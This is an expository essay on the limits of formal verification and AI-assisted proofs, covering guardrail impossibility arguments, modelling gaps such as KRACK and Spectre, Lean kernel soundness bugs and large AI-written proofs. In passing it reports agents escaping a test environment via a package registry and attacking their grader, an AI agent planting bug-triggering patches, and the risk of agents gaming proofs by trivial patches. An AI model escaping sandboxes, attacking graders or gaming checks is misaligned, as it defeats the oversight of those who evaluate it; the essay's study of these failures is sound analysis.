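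Yampolskiy (2020) concludes in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that we can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". Rice's theorem cannot explain this difference, because it doesn't rule out a proof for either system. The more important difference is that we can say what the tic-tac-toe program must do and check its code against that, but nobody knows how to do the same for a superintelligence.

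### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

Another impossibility argument starts from the incompleteness theorem, in which Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses the theorem to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every attack. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering dangerous requests. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that some prompt will always get past them.

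The proof adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the guardrails block. Γ is infinite, because adding a harmless opening to a blocked prompt produces a longer one that belongs in Γ too.
2. Pick a large number *n*. For each prompt *x* in Γ, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many *x*.
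3. Suppose that a reliable proof checker could verify the statement for some *x*. A search program could then go through all prompts and all proofs until it found a verified case, and output that *x*. This program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. It would output a prompt that no program of that length can output, which is a contradiction.
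4. The checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any *x*, although it is true for infinitely many.

So far this is a sound argument about proof checkers, but it does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not about whether it is dangerous. A filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Besides, *x* comes from Γ, so the guardrails block it by definition.

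A counterexample confirms that the inference fails. A chatbot could accept only 100 approved questions, give answers that its developers have reviewed, and block every other prompt. It would block infinitely many prompts, so every step of the proof would apply to it, yet no prompt could extract anything except the reviewed answers. This chatbot would not be very useful, but a general theorem about guardrails would have to cover it.

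Vassilev's version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has another flaw. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about *x* is false. Vassilev treats the checker's failure to verify this false statement as confirming the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

The practical claim has much better support than the theorem. Vassilev's example is a request to explain how people break bank encryption, which might come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. The article also cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. Such results are good evidence that current filters will keep failing, but they do not prove that every possible filter must fail.

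Vassilev also concedes that the proof doesn't show how to find an attack, so defenders can still make attacks harder. They can search for new attacks themselves, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. In the NIST announcement, Vassilev describes the aim as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is the effort standard, and the case for it doesn't depend on whether the theorem is correct.

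### Breaks, proofs and finite witnesses

Gödel's theorem does limit proofs of safety, but in a different way. Write V(*P*, *x*, *s*) for the claim that program *P*, given input *x*, violates its specification within *s* steps. Anybody can check such a claim by running *P* for *s* steps. In these terms,

*P* is unsafe if ∃*x* ∃*s* V(*P*, *x*, *s*), and
*P* is safe if ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬V(*P*, *x*, *s*).

Logicians call the claim that *P* is unsafe a Σ₁ statement and the claim that *P* is safe a Π₁ statement. A true Σ₁ statement has a finite witness, a single example that proves it, such as the request that wraps around in the flawed buffer routine. No single input can show that a Π₁ statement is true.

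A proof, however, is also a finite object that a computer can check, so defenders can look for a witness too, namely a proof that *P* is safe. As Kang and Kim describe, a finite proof usually covers infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step and rules out a violation. In a take-grant system, "nobody connected to Ann has this right" is an invariant. If it holds in the starting graph, Ann will never obtain the right.

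But some safe programs have no such witness. Let *T* be a consistent theory that is strong enough to reason about programs and whose proofs a computer can check. For any program *P*, a computer can run two searches side by side. The attack search tries every input for every number of steps, and the proof search tries every possible proof in *T* that *P* is safe. If *P* is unsafe, the attack search eventually succeeds. If every safe program had a proof in *T*, the proof search would eventually succeed whenever *P* was safe. The two searches together would then decide safety for every program, which is impossible, so some safe programs have no proof of safety in *T*.

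One example is a program that goes through all the proofs in *T* and reads outside the buffer if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. If *T* is consistent, it never finds one, so the program is safe. But a proof of this in *T* would also show that *T* is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger theory can prove the program safe, but then we have to trust that theory. Programs like this are artificial, and CSER is right that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Ordinary software usually lacks a safety proof because nobody has done the work of writing one.

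Better AI does not remove the theoretical limit. Kang and Kim prove that any AI system that searches for exploits and stops after a computable number of attempts will fail to find an exploit in infinitely many programs that have one, however well it chooses what to try. A more capable system can find more exploits and more proofs with the same budget, but its failure to find an exploit is still not a general test of safety.

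Strictly speaking, undecidability does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2^*n* states, so in principle one could check every state it can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory allows 2^8192 states, about 10^2466, so the obstacle in practice is the amount of computation required. Attackers may have an advantage here too. In access-matrix systems with one operation per command, every possible leak has a short demonstration, though it may be hard to find. Harrison and colleagues thought that probably no proof system guarantees equally short proofs of safety.

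### What the theorems forbid

The theorems rule out a verifier that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. They do not rule out a verifier that lacks one of these three properties. They also rule out a single consistent theory, with computer-checkable proofs, in which every safe program has a safety proof.

The take-grant test always gives a correct answer, but it handles only take-grant systems. A verifier can instead take any program as input and leave some undecided. Harrison and colleagues cite a precedent from programming language design. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, meaning that it allows two readings of the same text. But a standard check called the LR(*k*) test certifies many grammars as unambiguous, including those of most programming languages, and leaves the others undecided.

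A verifier's "don't know" is less of a problem for a designer than for someone assessing a finished system, because the designer can rewrite the program until the verifier accepts it. Kang and Kim therefore recommend building any system that contains an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

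## A proof holds for a model, and the model can be wrong

Designers cannot call a deployed system absolutely safe, even if it has a complete, machine-checked proof of safety. The proof is about a mathematical object, such as a program whose numbers and memory obey stated rules, while the deployed system is physical. People have to check by observation whether the two behave alike, and they can always overlook something.

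This argument works, unlike the one from undecidability, and it applies to a ten-line routine as much as to an operating system. But it doesn't establish how much doubt remains after a proof, or which parts of the system that doubt concerns.

### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, made this argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a conference on accidental nuclear war. The paper opens with an incident in October 1960, when the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar's designers had not thought of lunar echoes, so a proof that the system met their specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

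Smith argued that programs deal with the world through models, and that every model leaves most of the world out. A "correctness" proof compares a program with a specification, and both use the model's terms. But the program acts on the world itself, and Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, and claims about causes rest on experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

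Ten computer scientists sent the journal a furious letter, objecting that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, so Fetzer was refuting a view that nobody held. John Dobson and Brian Randell thought the field had invited the attack, because its public image went beyond what its practitioners privately believed. The logician Jon Barwise noted that all applied mathematics has the gap Fetzer described.

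Fetzer was right that a proof about a model can't guarantee how the real system will behave, and his critics were right that this is no reason to stop proving things. Engineers also use models to calculate how bridges will behave, and the calculations are useful. But the comparison with bridges understates the risk in security because an attacker, unlike the wind, searches for whatever the model leaves out.

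### Unknown properties and the modelling gap

Böhme (2024) makes a modern version of the argument in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, which lists nine obstacles to reliable claims about a system's security. One is that designers cannot specify a property they haven't thought of. In 2018 Google added an image-cropping tool to Android. Five years later, researchers noticed that the cropped-out part stayed in the file, so somebody who had cropped a credit card number out of a photo might have shared the number anyway. The requirement that cropping delete the data looks obvious in hindsight.

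A designer who knows which property the system needs must also define it precisely. For example, a designer who wants to stop attackers from running their own code might block a list of dangerous system calls. An attacker who can run code without using any call on the list defeats the purpose of the rule without breaking it.

Böhme also describes a modelling gap. Analysts reason about a simplified system and then make claims about the real one, so an attacker can look for a false assumption or a detail that the simplification left out. This problem affects testing tools and code scanners as well as proofs.

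His remedy is to treat each successful attack as a counterexample, as scientists do with a failed prediction:

1. Find an attack that succeeds despite the defence.
2. Repair the system, and also repair the defence, so that it would catch the most general form of this attack.
3. Look for the next one.

The second step is distinctive because most organisations repair the system but leave unchanged the test suite, specification or model that missed the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said in 1979 that program proofs would always lack a community like that of mathematicians, who read, reuse and attack one another's theorems. Böhme offers the procedure as a substitute for that community.

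Böhme goes too far in saying that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large system. The obstacles he describes prevent anyone from ruling out such flaws, but they don't show that the flaws exist. The evidence that they exist is the record of past attacks, which is long enough to make the assumption prudent but varies greatly from one part of the trusted base to another.

### The specification

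A fuzz harness is a small program that tests a library by feeding it generated inputs. Anthropic and the company Theorem have used AI agents to prove that such harnesses never crash. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that a theorem about a harness covers very little of the library. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a stream of bytes, reads from it in chunks and closes it. A cursor records how many bytes the client has read. If a client asks for more bytes than remain, the library should shorten the request, but the code compares the request with the total size of the stream rather than with the number of bytes remaining.

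The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read the cursor is at 0, so the number of bytes remaining equals the total size and the check is correct. A prover can therefore establish that the harness never crashes, for every input up to 64 megabytes. Now suppose that another program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, as the library's rules allow:

| | Cursor before | Bytes requested | Library's check | Positions copied |
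|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 40 | 40 ≤ 64, passes | 0 to 39 |
| Second read | 40 | 40 | 40 ≤ 64, passes | 40 to 79 |

The stream ends at position 63, which leaves only 24 bytes for the second read, so it also copies the next 16 bytes in memory. This is the same kind of fault as Heartbleed. The proof is valid, but it covers only programs that read once.

Lim and colleagues propose a different harness, which turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of legal calls. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. The proof would need the invariant that the cursor never passes the end of the stream. The second read breaks this invariant by moving the cursor to 80, so the attempted proof fails and exposes the bug. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write harnesses of this kind for 29 real libraries. On average, these call 89% of a library's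 functions, compared with 22% for the existing harnesses. Even without a proof, running them as ordinary tests revealed new bugs. The proofs will be harder because they must handle call sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues released the harnesses as open challenges.

A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions can never be met. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The input was deliberately false: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool translated it with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the translated statement has no counterexample and can be proved. A safety theorem that begins "for every valid configuration" is useless in the same way if the definition of "valid" accidentally excludes every configuration.

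### The environment

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that lets someone within radio range read traffic anyway.

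The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth as confirmation. Radio messages get lost, so if the confirmation doesn't arrive, the access point sends the third message again. KRACK uses this:

1. The attacker blocks the phone's confirmation. The phone has already installed the key and starts sending encrypted data.
2. The access point repeats the third message.
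3. The phone installs the same key again, which resets its packet counter to the starting value.

The phone encrypts each packet with a pad that it computes from the key and the packet counter. After the reset it uses the same pads a second time, which users of a one-time pad must never do. If two messages *M*₁ and *M*₂ share a pad *K*, the attacker intercepts *M*₁ ⊕ *K* and *M*₂ ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. Combining the two cancels the pad:

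(*M*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*M*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess one message, such as a standard web request, then has the other.

The key stays secret throughout, and both sides are who they claim to be, so the 2005 theorem still holds. But its model had no step in which a device installs a key, so it could not represent a device installing the same key twice. The repair followed Böhme's pattern. Manufacturers stopped their devices from reinstalling a key already in use, and in 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a proof for the patched protocol whose model includes key installation and packet counters.

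The escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 was similar. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make the deployed registry send requests of its own. A safety proof based on the tests' model of the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

### The hardware

Most proofs about software model a processor as a machine that carries out one instruction after another. But when a program reaches a check whose result isn't available yet, a real processor predicts the outcome, carries on, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018, exploits traces left by the discarded work.

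For example, the corrected buffer routine from the start has a proof that no request makes it read outside positions 0 to 9. Suppose later code uses each byte the routine reads to look up an entry in a large table.

1. The attacker sends many valid requests, which lead the processor to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker asks for position 12, which holds a byte of somebody's password. While the check is pending, the processor reads that byte, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of the table.
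3. The check fails. The processor discards the results, but entry 83 stays in its cache, a small store of recently used data.
4. The attacker times access to each entry. Entry 83 is noticeably faster, so the byte was 83.

In the model, the routine never reads position 12, and the program's official results agree. The leak is in the timing, which the model leaves out.

Böhme counts Spectre as a violation of the confidentiality that Murray and colleagues had proved for the seL4 microkernel in 2013. This is a little unfair, because the proof excluded timing from the start, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who had concluded that seL4 could not leak secrets. Adding the missing property to the specification is also difficult. The specification could forbid speculation on branches that depend on secrets, or require that cache behaviour not depend on secrets, but each rule covers only some of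 the techniques that processors use to save time.

Hardware can also violate its specification. A fault in AMD's Zen 2 chips, disclosed in 2023, leaked data from basic operations such as copying memory, even between virtual machines that were supposed to be isolated. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory works correctly does not apply to a machine under that attack.

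### Translation to machine code

People usually write and verify source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), where a mistranslation is especially awkward. A zkVM runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly, so other people can trust the output without repeating the computation. But the proof is about the compiled program, so if the compiler made a mistake, the zkVM produces a valid proof of a computation that differs from the one in the source code.

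Tan and colleagues collected 88 known compiler bugs that affect programs written in Rust. Of these, 48 could produce a wrong output on SP1, a popular zkVM. Existing programs seldom trigger these bugs by accident. In 447 of 552 combinations of program and bug, the faulty and repaired compilers produced identical files, and in the rest they found no difference in behaviour.

An attacker who can contribute code can trigger a bug deliberately. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write patches that looked like ordinary improvements and left the meaning of the source code unchanged, but triggered a known bug. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a typical cost of $40 per project. Usually the resulting program failed on some valid input, but in four cases it gave a wrong output.

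One patch was for a photo editor whose users can prove that a published picture is an edited version of a signed original. It adds a faster method for small changes in brightness and sends a change of −128 to the old method. The patch relies on wraparound to recognise −128. An eight-bit signed number runs from −128 to 127, so negating −128 gives −128 again. The faulty compiler generates code as if negation never wrapped, so the test misses −128, the fast method darkens the picture by zero, and SP1 would certify the unchanged picture as the darkened one. A reviewer's proof that the patch's source code is correct would be valid but would not have stopped the attack.

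Designers can remove the compiler from the trusted base by proving the compiled program itself correct, or by using a verified compiler. They also need to watch for errors in translating existing code into a mathematical model. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models written by leading AI systems had almost perfect syntax but matched the real code only about 46% of the time. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude to model the part of the database Etcd that keeps its copies in agreement, it produced a model that passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, because it essentially reproduced the specification in the original paper on the algorithm.

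### The proof checker

The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written with AI assistance. Openwall (2026) records that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it, and that Lean's report of the proof's assumptions showed nothing unusual.

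The disproof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. A soundness bug like this one lets someone prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including "this program is safe". Kiran Gopinathan traced the bug three days later. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report, according to their account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as quoted by skybrian.

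Nanoda did not have the same bug. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), Kumar's technique could combine the kernel's bug with an unrelated one in nanoda. Two checkers are still better than one, since a forger has to find a flaw in each and exploit both in a single proof. But a second checker doesn't make forgery impossible. Lean later reported another kernel bug for which nanoda accepted the same bogus proof.

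People found other soundness bugs in Lean's kernel that summer and autumn. The week before, the developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Kang and Kim report three more that OpenAI found by using AI to attack the kernel. Lean isn't unusual in having soundness bugs. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4's proofs, has had them too.

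The known exploits are elaborate, and an honest mathematician is unlikely to produce one by accident. The risk is greater when a proof's author gains from having it accepted, as an AI agent may if its training rewards accepted proofs. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the program that graded them before they attacked anything else. Anyone checking proofs from such an author needs a threat model for the checker too.

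Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used a command that lets Lean's compiler do a calculation, so the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. Trail of Bits points out that Lean lists this extra assumption on request.

### Where verified software has failed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the operating system and network. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The team found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part to get right and often have bugs in comparable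 unverified systems.

The vulnerabilities reported in a 2026 dispute about cryptographic libraries were distributed similarly. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a message counter wrapped around to zero, so the library reused values that must never repeat, much as KRACK forces a phone to do.

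Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief scientist, replied that verified software normally fails this way. He writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that bugs have repeatedly appeared in wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. He had introduced one of the libcrux bugs himself, in a code path that his test machines never used. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

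Kobeissi's firm answered with three. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", identifies two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. One is in a step that expands a *d*-bit number *x*. The standard requires (3329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down, but the specification had 1664 in place of 2^(*d*−1). For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the answer should be 0, but the specification gave 832. The running code used the right formula.

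No valid proof could have shown that the correct code matched the wrong specification, but the build settings made the checker accept that they matched without proof. The third error was a lemma stating that numbers from 0 to 4095 fit in a single bit. It went undetected because the build skipped slow proofs by default. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification of all the code, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that included the slow proofs. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed that module as fully verified.

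Symbolic Software is not neutral, and it later released a competitor to hpke-rs, but anyone can check the arithmetic. These three errors did not make the deployed code misbehave, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's main point about where harmful bugs occur. But they undermine the label "verified", which is only informative if somebody runs the proofs. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, though its documentation was better and its proofs were checked more consistently.

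Both known bugs in the verified zlib library also lay outside the proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the library's own code. The post compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which researchers in 2011 found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

### When the list of assumptions is short

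These cases suggest that a proof is useful even without an absolute guarantee, because it narrows the possible location of a flaw from the whole program to the trusted base, which people can examine item by item. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed only at the assumptions of the three systems they studied, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Kang and Kim sort what remains into four conditions. The checker must accept only real proofs, the theory *T* behind it must be consistent, the definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the model must fit the deployed system. Consistency is enough for the second condition because an unsafe program violates safety on some input after finitely many steps, and *T* can verify any finite run. If *T* proved such a program safe, *T* would also prove it unsafe and would therefore be inconsistent.

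Every proof in *T* relies on that one assumption, which logicians have studied for about a century. Similarly, everyone who uses a proof checker is exposed to its bugs and benefits from its fixes. A new verified system therefore mainly requires us to trust its specification and the claim that the model fits. This can leave much less code to review. In HACL\*, an older library that Bhargavan helped to build, 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, which are accompanied by 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan says that most of the project's bugs have been in the unverified part. A reviewer can read 1,800 lines carefully, though the compilers and the verification tool also need to be right.

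The list is shortest for a program with a narrow job that we can define mathematically. A proof checker, for example, reads a file and outputs yes or no. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes checkers verified down to machine code. We still have to trust the definitions of the input format and of the logic or problem in question, the model of the machine, and the theorem prover that checked the verification.

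Broad interfaces make the list longer. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each offers more than 2,000 functions. A harness covering all of them would be too large for anyone to review properly, and an unreviewed specification does not deserve much trust. The list also grows when the attacker can measure time or power consumption, because the model must then include details of the processor that manufacturers may not publish.

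However, counting the lines in a list of assumptions can mislead. One line in seL4's list, "The hardware works to specification", covers a chip with billions of transistors that the kernel's developers cannot inspect. A short list reduces doubt only as far as somebody can check each item, and most users have little evidence about this one beyond the manufacturer's testing and the attacks made public so far.

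## What a complete proof costs, and how AI has changed the cost

Most developers never considered the trusted base, because proving their software correct would have cost many times more than writing it. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Donaldson puts its refinement proofs, which show that the C code meets its specification, at around 165,000 lines. Lim and colleagues estimate that the kernel took two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

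CompCert, the verified C compiler, needed less proof for its size. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for its correctness proof, a little over five lines of proof per line of compiler. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight, presumably from a different way of counting.

In 2026 AI systems began to write proofs for ordinary software with very little human labour. In one project the proofs were about a thousand times as long in total as seL4's, but they mostly establish weaker properties.

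### Visiting every state

A proof takes the least human effort when a computer finds it by itself. A model checker does this by visiting every state a system can reach and looking for a violation. It can finish in seconds on a small design, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion.

If twenty machines share a file and each can be in one of ten states, such as "idle" or "waiting to write", the whole system has 10^20 possible states. A checker that visited a billion states a second would need about three thousand years to visit them all, and each extra machine would multiply that time by ten.

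Model checkers use shortcuts, but the time saved depends on the system. If the twenty machines are interchangeable and each one communicates with all the others, the checker only needs to track how many machines are in each state. That leaves about ten million cases, which it can check in a hundredth of a second. If the machines form a ring and communicate only with their neighbours, the checker can treat rotations of the ring as equivalent, but this reduces the work by a factor of only about twenty, and the job still takes 160 years. If the machines all differ, neither shortcut applies. The checker can also discard detail, for example by recording only whether a number is zero, but then it may report faults that the real system cannot have.

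### Writing the argument by hand

An invariant avoids state explosion because one argument covers all the states. But somebody has to find the invariant and show that every operation preserves it. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls spending entire days on quite simple proofs and sometimes discovering after many hours that the statement was false.

The work also grows faster than the program. Donaldson cites a study of the seL4 proofs and other large verification projects, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Part of the reason is probably that someone must show that each operation preserves every property that must always hold. A kernel with ten operations and ten such properties needs 100 arguments, and one with twenty of each needs 400.

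A crude extrapolation from seL4 shows why nobody tried a complete proof on large systems. A program with a million lines is about 115 times the size of seL4. If the effort per line stayed the same, verifying it would take 2,300 person-years. If the statement to be proved grew in proportion to the code, and the effort grew with the square of the statement's size, it would take about 260,000 person-years.

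Some verification languages, including Dafny, reduce the labour by passing routine steps to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Donaldson reports that these solvers are fragile. Renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a working proof fail, and the user gets few clues about what to change. Engineers on one verified system at Amazon found that the problem got worse as their code grew, until it delayed releases.

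### Proofs that break when the code changes

Suppose the programmers of the buffer routine decide to let the buffer grow. They must restate the specification "positions 0 to 9" in terms of the current length and redo the proof. They must also redo the proof of any other code that relied on the old limit, and confirm that nothing can shrink the buffer between the check and the read.

The seL4 team had to re-verify the kernel after adding reply capabilities, which give a program a one-time right to answer a message. The re-verification took about a person-year, half the labour it took to build the whole kernel.

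De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who doubted that program proofs would ever have a community of readers, also predicted this difficulty in 1979. "The discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification," they wrote. They granted that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that would stay the same, but people keep modifying real programs. They saw no reason to believe that verifying a modified version would be any easier than verifying the original.

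They seem to have been too pessimistic on that last point, since re-verifying seL4 took about a twentieth of the original effort. But they were right about the economics, because few software companies would spend a person-year of specialist labour on each new feature, and there were never many specialists to hire.

### Proofs that nobody needs to read

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make formal verification mainstream because a proof needs only a proof checker, whereas AI-written code needs a reviewer. If a language model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Langley similarly argues that once the statement is correct, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, so long as it exists. He mentions two exceptions, which are that people may have to repair the proof when the code changes and that a sufficiently complicated proof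 can exhaust the checker's memory.

The soundness bugs in Lean weaken the argument slightly, but it has held up well in practice. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer's account, describes an early stage, when Claude could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as "project manager". Donaldson, who now leads a publicly funded project on AI-assisted verification, noticed a sudden, large improvement with the best models of late 2025.

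By September 2026, writing a machine-checked proof required much less work from experts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, while Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

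In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied the same ability to existing software. They avoided the work of writing specifications by using the fuzz harnesses that developers already maintain for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Lim and colleagues describe the pipeline:

1. The pipeline compiles a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The compiler adds checks that turn an illegal memory access into a crash, so that it cannot pass unnoticed.
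2. A tool combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a genuine bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

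The agent could cheat at the last step, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, rewards the agent for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for auditing.

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, every response that the modelled operating system can give and every memory layout. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. Anthropic and Theorem could raise the 64 MB limit by generating the theorem again and repeating the proof. The current limit leaves some realistic bugs outside the proof, such as a 32-bit byte counter that wraps around only after four gigabytes.

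Claude proved 239 such theorems, covering entry points in 123 libraries, and found hundreds of bugs in the process, even though fuzzers had already tested these libraries. Some of the bugs need an input of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. Some had escaped detection for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes one, a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files.

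The pipeline also changes the economics of the 1979 objection. The theorem is about one compiled program, so even a small change to the source code means there is a new theorem to prove. An agent can try to prove it, as it does after each patch, and this takes computation rather than a year of an expert's time. But Lim and colleagues say that the token cost of writing proofs, the charge for the text that the model reads and produces, has to fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. Reusing proofs would help, since many of these programs contain the same standard routines.

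Each theorem covers only the calls its harness makes, and it doesn't require the library to give correct answers, except where the harness checks them. Some harnesses do, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

OpenNET describes two experiments with stronger specifications. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published zlib standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. The new interpreter agreed with the usual one on 99.95% of 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases.

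### Signal's encryption

The agents in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, proved a harder kind of property, that a compiled program provides the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Because the proof covers the instructions the processor executes, it leaves less room for the kind of mismatch between protocol and product that undermined the Bluetooth proof, though it still depends on hardness assumptions.

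*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what the agents should prove, and the agents finished in four weeks. Only about 1% of the code needed human review. DeepMind says similar tasks have taken expert teams years.

Reported lengths for the proof differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, their summary for DeepMind, give "over three million lines", while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million. Either figure would be far more than a human team has written for a single program.

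DeepMind also tested whether its specification could detect real faults by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This test helps guard against theorems whose assumptions can never be met, since those theorems would also hold for the faulty code. But two known bugs are a small sample, and a specification that catches both could still omit something.

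The program that DeepMind verified is a small harness for one-to-one sessions and messages. EconoTimes points out that it does not include all of libsignal, Signal's own library of cryptographic code. Signal users also depend on the rest of the app and on their phone's operating system.

### From RISC-V to ordinary computers

Choosing RISC-V made Anthropic and Theorem's work easier, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published a first result six weeks later. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete run of a Linux program, from when the system starts it until it exits.

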